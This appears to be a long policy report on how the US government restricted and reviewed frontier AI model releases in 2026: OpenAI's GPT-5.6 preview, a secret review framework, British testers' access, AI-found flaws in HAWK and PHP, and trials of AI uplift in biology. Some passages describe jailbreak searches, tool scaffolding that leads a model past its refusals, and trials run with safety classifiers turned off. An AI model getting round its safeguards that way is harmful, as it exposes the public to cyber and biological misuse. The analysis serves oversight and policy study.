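Two weeks after the Commerce Department used a legal order to force Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI agreed to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the White House's request. OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies on 26 June 2026 and released it broadly on 9 July. The executive order's testing scheme did not exist yet, so officials and the company settled the terms as they went.

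### A preview for about 20 companies

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect to need government approval for each customer. The request to limit the release came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two days before the preview. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

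A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) supports that description. It reports that Sol, the most powerful of the model's three versions, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on a hacking test called ExploitBench while producing about a third as much output.

OpenAI also said that Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its safety policy. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project that Google's Chrome is built on, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not combine them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical". Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser.

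The two assessments are compatible because they use different thresholds. The government seems to have asked whether the model matched Mythos Preview, while OpenAI asked whether the model could attack well-protected software without help. A model can therefore fall below its developer's highest threshold and still worry officials. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

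OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited requests and added classifiers that check an answer while the model is writing it. In riskier cases, the classifiers can pause the answer until a larger model has reviewed the conversation. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, but that figure does not show how well the safeguards held.

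OpenAI accepted the limits but argued that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The company called the preview the strongest path to a broad release while officials finished the executive order's framework.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had changed the model during the preview, and OpenAI did not answer Nextgov's questions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the extra testing found a problem or only confirmed what OpenAI had already reported.

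### Thirteen days for repairs

The preview came only 13 days before the broad release, which gave defenders very little time to fix flaws. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took an average of two weeks to patch, counting only completed patches. Landolt and colleagues used 63 days as the average time companies need to fix a known flaw.

If one of the 20 companies had used GPT-5.6 to find a software flaw on the first day, it would have had about a 60% chance of finishing the patch before the broad release if repairs took two weeks on average, and about a 19% chance if they took 63 days. For a flaw found a week later, the chances fall to about 35% and 9%. These figures assume that repair times vary as they do in Commey's model. Users would still have had to install the patch once it was finished.

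Even a few repairs could have been valuable if the 20 companies made software that many others run. But OpenAI had not named any of the companies when the preview began, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published a count of the flaws these companies found or fixed, so nobody can compare repairs with reports for GPT-5.6. Anthropic's dashboard has gaps, but it shows that repairs lag far behind reports.

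Repair may not have been the preview's main purpose. OpenAI described the preview partly as a test of its safeguards, including whether they blocked too much legitimate work, and Lutnick wanted assurance that agencies had tested the model. Thirteen days may be enough to test the safeguards and provide that assurance. But OpenAI called the recipients "trusted partners", as the executive order does. The term makes the preview sound more like a defender-first release than it was, since the limits kept GPT-5.6 from most defenders as well as from attackers.

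### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the administration had finalized its voluntary tests of hacking ability (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. Officials went through the framework with AI companies the next day. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would learn the details.

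The National Cyber Director's office had reportedly already sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly returned edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. Consulting them was sensible because developers know things about their models that officials don't, but consulting their smaller competitors too would have been fairer.

The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so public descriptions of it come from people who spoke to reporters. They told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day government review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

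Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This should make the tests more accurate, since AISI found that two versions of Mythos Preview had quite different success rates. But submitting later gives developers less time to correct whatever the testers find.

The leaked definition is broader than the executive order's threshold, which was based only on hacking ability, because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. Rozen describes the tests as measures of hacking ability, so the broader wording may make no difference in practice. But developers can't tell from public information whether the framework covers a model that is excellent at biology and mediocre at hacking.

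The definition excludes open models, including many of the strongest Chinese ones. Even if it covered them, a Chinese company would be unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to an American spy agency. The framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. The Commerce centre can still test Chinese models once they are released, as it did with GLM-5.2.

Nvidia sent staff to the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of open models and had met Lutnick and President Trump the week before, but that does not show that Nvidia brought about the exclusion of open models from the framework. Officials have since considered extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open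 Models*.

Developers of open models can take part in Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). They can therefore help repair software without submitting their own models for review.

The NSA wants access to more AI models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the agency was taking a key role in the testing, though its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Wider access would make a dangerous model less likely to escape notice, but it would also give a spy agency early use of more hacking tools.

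### The case for secrecy

According to The Daily Signal, defenders of the secrecy cite national security and the fact that the framework is still evolving. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that some secrecy may be unavoidable because the cyber benchmark is classified. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he told The Daily Signal that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works."

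Chilson has the better argument. An attacker would gain little from knowing which official makes the final decision, how long a review lasts, or how a developer can challenge the result. The fact that the framework is still changing is a weak reason to withhold it, since NIST routinely publishes draft guides that it expects to change. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute adds that the government's evaluations are secret too, so the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good.

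Secrecy also gives the largest companies an advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that the secret framework entrenches the biggest AI companies while everyone else works without knowing the rules. Small developers may see little immediate effect, because companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework. But a small company that catches up would be reviewed under rules that its rivals had read and that three of them had edited.

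Adam Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 13 October 2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Who chooses the partners

Under the executive order, the developer and the government choose trusted partners together. Accounts differ on how the partners for GPT-5.6 were chosen. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report in The Information that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman's version is probably closer to the truth, since Axios and the Associated Press also reported that the government had approved the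 companies.

In July CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would decide which organisations get new models early. Quartz (2026) notes that the report relied on one person familiar with the matter. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* points out that until then Anthropic had controlled access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. CNBC also quoted a White House official denying that the government approves AI model releases. This does not fully contradict the report, because the government could choose who gets a model first and still leave the public release to the company.

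The administration has not published its criteria for choosing partners. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Early access has commercial value beyond security. A bank that receives a model a month before its competitors could use it to fix security flaws and, unless the terms of access forbid it, to rewrite its trading software.

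In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner describes two ways a president could abuse this power. The administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. Or it could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, release its own. Conner presents both cases as hypothetical and offers no evidence that either has happened. But if the list of partners is secret, the public has no reliable way to find out whether either has.

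Publishing criteria, such as the ones Mingyan Liu proposed in the Federation of American Scientists memo, would make favouritism easier to spot, and so would publishing the partners' names. Anthropic named eleven Glasswing partners on the day it announced the programme, so publishing names is evidently practical.

### Later models and the British testers

The public knew about the limits on GPT-5.6 because OpenAI announced them. The framework's secrecy makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI's GPT-6 models or Google's Gemini 4 went through the 30-day review, or which partners got them early. This missing information matters most for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI rated it as more capable at hacking than GPT-5.6.

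More became known about Claude Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's later models, because of a dispute over British access. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a shorter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

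Anthropic responded by restricting access to Mythos 5.1, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI, so British testers may have started losing access before Politico's story appeared. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing, while Reuters describes a request.

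Giving American agencies access first has some justification, because every additional recipient makes a leak more likely and those agencies are responsible for American networks. But AISI had been testing leading models for almost three years and had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so excluding it deprives American users of a useful check. Many software flaws also affect both countries, so if AISI finds one and the software's maker patches it, American hospitals benefit as much as British ones.

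The delay would hurt British defenders more directly. If AISI gets a model only at public release, the National Cyber Security Centre can't use AISI's findings to warn British organisations until attackers have the model too. Nobody has published an estimate of the harm from the September request, and the harm may have been small because the request did not last long.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, says that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and reports that it also restored AISI's access to unreleased Google DeepMind models. Britain's access still depends on the goodwill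 of the companies and the White House. The administration has not said publicly whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner.

### A licence in all but name?

Conner argues that the administration has created a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. He says the administration decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks the export controls on Anthropic, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to licensing, though none of them does alone.

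This criticism comes from the centre-right as well as the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published by the centre-right think tank Foundation for American Innovation on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". It adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

Officials deny that any such system exists. The executive order rules out using its scheme to create a mandatory licence. When Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

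The officials appear to be right on the legal point. They have not identified any law that would have stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune (2026).

But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models within hours, and Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department later hinted that it could act against others. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch" and called the limited preview "bad news". OpenAI probably complied with the government's request at least partly because of the threat of similar action.

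The evidence for coercion isn't conclusive. A source told Axios that OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. There is also no public example of a company defying a request under the August framework. Such a case would be the best test of whether the framework is voluntary.

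A formal licence would let developers read the criteria, receive a decision with reasons and appeal against it, protections they lack now. Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the FRONTIER Act, complained in June that the administration was choosing who got the newest model with "No law. No process. No oversight." Conner doesn't object in principle to government power over dangerous models, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule them.

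The administration's other actions in the autumn combined self-regulation with a reporting requirement. In late September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 9 October Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times.

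The best defence of the informal approach is that it was fast. GPT-5.6 was ready in June, the framework was not due until August, and a licensing law would have taken much longer. By asking, officials got extra testing within days, and OpenAI got its broad release less than two weeks later. The need for speed was a reasonable excuse for an improvised process in June, but a much weaker one by October, when the administration had a finished framework that it could have published.

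## Repairing a flaw in HAWK and in PHP

Early access to a model is useful only if people can repair the flaws it finds, which can take anywhere from hours to years. Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and HAWK's designers withdrew it in July 2026, a day after the news came out. In October, the owners of a large share of the world's websites had to install an emergency update after AI-assisted audits found two flaws in the programming language PHP.

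### A weakness in a design nobody used

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could forge most of the signatures now in use, so in 2022 NIST asked cryptographers to propose more schemes that would resist them. One proposal, HAWK, came from a team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST kept HAWK as one of nine candidates (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

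The Anthropic researcher who worked with the model on HAWK knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped the model organise its work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

Anthropic says the attack halves HAWK's effective key size. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the key size reduces that work by far more than half. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost strength but removed much of the reason to choose HAWK over its rivals.

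Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours and that the team withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication. The newsletter rightly warns against treating those 17 hours as the time the designers needed to judge the attack, since they had known about it for weeks.

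Withdrawing HAWK was a complete repair because no deployed system used it. Nobody had to install anything, and criminals had no systems to target with the published attack. NIST still had eight other candidates. NIST reviews candidates to catch such weaknesses, and in a related NIST contest, an attack that took an hour on a laptop broke an earlier candidate, SIKE.

### Replacing cryptography already in use

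If the same model had found a comparable weakness in a signature scheme that browsers, banks and car makers already used, the designers could not have withdrawn the scheme in a day. Both ends of a connection must support a new algorithm before either can drop the old one. Some devices check their updates with a signature scheme built into the hardware, so owners may have to replace them. Repairing an encryption scheme also doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already copied and stored.

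The planned move to quantum-resistant cryptography gives an idea of how long it takes to replace cryptographic algorithms. NIST published its first three finished standards in 2024. In March 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to find their vulnerable systems and plan the change by 2028, complete the most urgent work by 2031 and finish by 2035. A 2022 US presidential memorandum also set 2035 as the goal. These timetables were based on the assumption that no quantum computer could yet break the old algorithms, but an attacker might be able to exploit a mathematical flaw immediately, using ordinary computers.

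In an emergency, the few companies that make the main browsers could probably switch much faster than that if they had a finished replacement. HAWK was a candidate for a further set of standards, which would give organisations more alternatives. In February, Mattsson predicted in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes* (2026) that NIST would not finish any of these standards until around 2030, too late to help long-lived devices meet a 2035 deadline. After the withdrawal, Encryption Consulting, which sells migration services, advised organisations to keep moving to the standards NIST had already finished.

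Checking a discovery can use up part of a head start too. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, though the full cipher is unaffected. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone could run it. The AES attack is far too slow to run, and two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in it. If a model reported a similarly theoretical flaw in a cipher people rely on, defenders could spend the first month deciding whether to believe it. Anthropic says academia, government and industry still need to work out how to respond to a flaw with immediate effects.

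### From a warning in 2024 to a fix in October

PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. The two flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. According to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. At the time, nobody knew how to exploit it. Every proposed fix risked breaking websites or add-on software, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. Work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay a "structural failure".

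AI-assisted audits ended the argument. The security company Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026 under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August, Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause, and OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. Wiz, a cloud security company, sent a report on 24 August. Fixing the flaw then became the top priority for the foundation's security staff.

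Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI had made that model available to the public three weeks before the audit began, so an attacker could have used it to look for the same flaw, although its safeguards might have blocked some of the work. PHP's defenders had a head start because the finders kept the flaw secret while the maintainers worked, not because access to the model was restricted.

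The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after the first August reports. Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for serious flaws, which takes effect in January 2027, would have expired on 10 September. Even with a 14-day extension, PHP's users would have been exposed for almost four weeks. But three teams reported the problem within two weeks of each other, which supports Anthropic and Google's view that flaws no longer stay secret for long. Both points are sound, and they conflict most for software like PHP, where a hasty repair can break other people's programs.

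### How word got out

The maintainers gave the patch to software distributors in advance, so that users could update as soon as the flaws became public. On 20 October, two days before the intended release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the maintainers brought the release forward by a day but could not publish immediately because they were still packaging the fix.

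Early on 21 October one of the distributors, Chainguard, shipped the fix to its customers without waiting for the others. The foundation objected that attackers could study the fix before everybody else received it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not withstand scrutiny. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, notes that Amazon later said it had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. Somebody may therefore have known about the flaws before the leak, but one attempt is a weak reason to expose the fix to every attacker.

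The foundation's worry about the fix was realistic. In July, attackers began using a flaw in the WordPress publishing system about 90 minutes after the emergency patch came out, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*. If site owners take a day on average to install a patch, and their times vary as Commey's model assumes, only about 6% will have installed it after 90 minutes.

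### Why websites went offline

For most of a day, attackers had clues about the flaws while most site owners had no fix. Security agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider taking their systems offline. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, did so as a precaution until it could patch safely, and some readers lost access to parts of the encyclopedia. Alion (2026), in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*, also lists the Finnish government and Edinburgh's city council among those whose sites went down. The BBC temporarily limited access, and banks and airlines in Japan suspended services.

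The fix came out at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Wikimedia, which has its own engineers, marked its work complete about ten and a half hours later, at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes other operators spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed.

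Some sites had protection before they had a patch. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, began blocking attacks at 03:02 UTC on 21 October (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*), 11 hours before the fix. Such a filter leaves the flaw in place and may miss a new form of the attack, but one company can switch it on for all its customers at once. OpenAI and its partners had prepared such protections while the flaws were still secret, which was probably one of the best uses of the head start.

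### Attacks and installation

Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaw in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the next day. Yet German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). A vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

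The first solid evidence of working attacks came on 26 October, five days after the fix. A researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 takeovers of unpatched decoy servers, which he had set up to favour the attacker. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also reports that Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a claim linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. If owners took a day on average to patch, more than 99% of them would have done so within five days.

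By December people were debating whether the industry had overreacted to PHP2Shell and other flaws that AI found during what some called "Black October", a question Irei (2026) raises in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The low number of known break-ins is weak evidence of overreaction, since patches, filters and shutdowns all made attacks less likely to succeed. Luck also helped. Adrian Sanabria, a security commentator, wrote in the second week that the flaws were very hard to exploit and that the public attack programs did not seem to work. Calif and the security firm Trail of Bits reportedly had working programs but did not release them. The agencies could not have known on 21 October how long that difficulty would delay attackers.

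Many servers may never get the fix. The PHP project patched only version 8.2 and later, but Wiz found that every version from the past decade had at least one of the flaws. An analysis by VirusTotal, which Greig cites, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 reported a version that the project no longer supports, and only 85,000 had been running the latest release just before the emergency. The count covers all visible PHP servers, whether or not they are vulnerable, and some suppliers maintain old versions for their customers. Cisco's security researchers still estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might not receive a patch.

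PHP is also built into routers, storage devices and other office equipment. Manufacturers may never release a fix for older devices, such as a 12-year-old router. Sanabria considers such devices a low risk unless they are exposed to untrusted networks, so the practical remedy is to isolate or replace them.

### Degrees of patchability

The flaws in HAWK and PHP were both patchable, but the repairs differed so much that the label "patchable" is of little use for planning a release.

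| | HAWK | PHP websites | Old devices containing PHP | Cryptography in wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who must act | The designers | Maintainers, distributors and site owners | The manufacturer, then the owner | Standards bodies, manufacturers and both ends of every connection |
| Time to repair | A day after publication | 71 days for the fix, then hours or more to install it | Possibly never | Years |
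| Whether the fix reveals the flaw | Yes, but harmlessly | Yes | Yes, through the fix for newer versions | Suddenly dropping an algorithm would be a strong hint |

The length of a useful head start depends mostly on the slowest person who has to act. Suppose replacing a flawed algorithm takes five years on average for each system, and attackers need one year on average to find the flaw themselves. In Commey's model, only about 17% of systems would switch in time, even if the developer never released its AI model. A 30-day government review would barely change that figure. Early access could still help if it let people start the replacement sooner or identify the few systems that most need to switch first.

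The secret is also harder to keep when many people must act. Telling every distributor about the PHP patch let more users update on the first day, but it gave more companies the chance to break the agreement, and one did. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, OpenAI based its five-stage disclosure plan on the PHP work, and the plan lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. That is sensible, since maintainers know best who needs the patch to protect the most users. They will still have to prepare for a leak by having filters ready before the patch is finished and planning a release they can bring forward at short notice.

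## Biological misuse, where no patch exists

PHP's maintainers took 71 days to fix the flaws, but the update then protected every website that installed it. The human body has no equivalent update. If an AI model can help someone make a dangerous virus, giving biologists the model a month early leaves everyone else as easy to infect as before. Companies and governments have therefore relied on other measures, such as blocking the dangerous help, vetting the people who get it, and controlling the supply of made-to-order DNA.

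### Why a head start does less in biology

Learning that an AI model can coach amateurs in virology doesn't reveal which of many possible diseases to prepare for, whereas finding a software flaw reveals what needs repair.

Even after scientists identify a disease, protecting people from it takes a long time. Western regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was far faster than for any earlier disease, and much of the world waited longer for a dose. A software maker can copy a patch for almost nothing, but a factory has to make every dose of vaccine. Governments can stockpile medicines, but only for diseases they expect. Better detection gives people more time to respond but doesn't make anyone immune.

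Suppose a vaccine takes 11 months on average, and attackers need a year on average to find an equally helpful AI model elsewhere. In Commey's model, a 30-day head start would succeed about 8% of the time, and only against the one disease the defenders had chosen.

Biologists who get early access to a model can't make it safe to release more widely, so the developer may have to keep access restricted for as long as the dangerous ability remains rare.

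Some people think this view is too gloomy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threat to biosecurity. There is some evidence of this potential. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, design proteins that bind to 12 targets in or on cells and viruses, an early step in making many drugs. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, outside laboratories found that nearly half the designs worked, compared with a usual 10–15%. One target was a protein from the Nipah virus, which is often fatal. Turning such a design into a medicine takes years of development and trials, so early access could improve defences in the long run but would do little in a 30-day window.

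### Trials with novices

Biological threat models usually assume the attacker is a novice, a trained scientist working alone, or a state weapons programme. Most published trials study novices, because researchers can recruit them and compare those who have AI with those who don't.

Early trials found that access to AI had little effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, too small to distinguish from chance. In an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, teams planned attacks on paper, and those with access to AI did not produce plans that were significantly more or less workable, statistically, than those without it.

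More recent models made a much larger difference on computer-based problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each did all their work under one of these two conditions. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the problem sets had results from experts who used only the internet, and novices with AI beat those experts on three.

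The size of that effect makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the study has weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice problems, and participants knew whether they had AI. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models as effectively as they could have.

None of these studies required anyone to work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial that did. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, each person had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped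 laboratory to attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they worked with is not known to cause disease.

Very few people finished the three core tasks: four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on some other measures. In that group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and participants got further through most of the intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

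The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not make novices several times better at this kind of work, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, almost three times the share that did. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

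### Why the results disagree

In the computer-based study, a correct answer earned full marks, whereas participants in the laboratory trial also had to recognise that an answer was correct, use the equipment and notice when something had gone wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

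Besides lacking practical skill, some participants chose the wrong materials or method. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' chats and notebooks. One of the tasks began with a choice of materials and method that people could make at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and method, so the success rate at the practical stage was about 41%, not 21%.

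The AI models had often given wrong advice at that stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes. The newer models also handled badly written questions better. This suggests that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, though only running it could confirm that. People who chose correctly may have been more capable from the start, in which case the 41% overstates how well the others would have done with better advice.

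Each kind of evidence also assumes a different attacker.

| Evidence | Who does the work | What the attacker already has | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | The AI model alone | Enough skill to use the answers | Whether a person can act on the answers |
| Computer-based trial | Novices with AI | Time and a computer | Laboratory work |
| Laboratory trial | Novices with AI | A laboratory and its supplies | Getting the laboratory, and help from other people |
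| Tests of AI agents | An AI model with tools | A working set-up for the agent | Most physical work and supplies |

In terms of Zhang's six attributes of attackers, participants in the laboratory trial had almost no expertise but had equipment that few novices could get. That equipment made the task easier than it would be for a real novice, but working alone, being unable to study at home and having only 156 hours made it harder. The trial provides even less evidence about Zhang's example of a radicalised microbiologist, who already has the practical skill.

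*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people rely too much on a lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse, since the simplest route requires only basic skills. The authors' organisation, SecureBio, develops tests of biological risk and so benefits from concern about it, but the trial gives their argument some support. The trial's researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but it turned out to be easier than that, even without AI.

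### AI agents and expert users

AI models also increasingly do parts of the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, reports that agents match or exceed experts on some biological tasks. Major AI companies already use these tests before releases. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make it more capable, and can even lead it to provide help it would otherwise refuse. Testing the model alone may therefore underestimate the risk.

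AI has greatly improved professional laboratory work in at least one case. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 suggest improvements to a standard laboratory method over several rounds of experiments, and its changes made the method 79 times as efficient. The work covered only one harmless method, but it shows why a trial with novices can't put an upper limit on how much AI helps experts.

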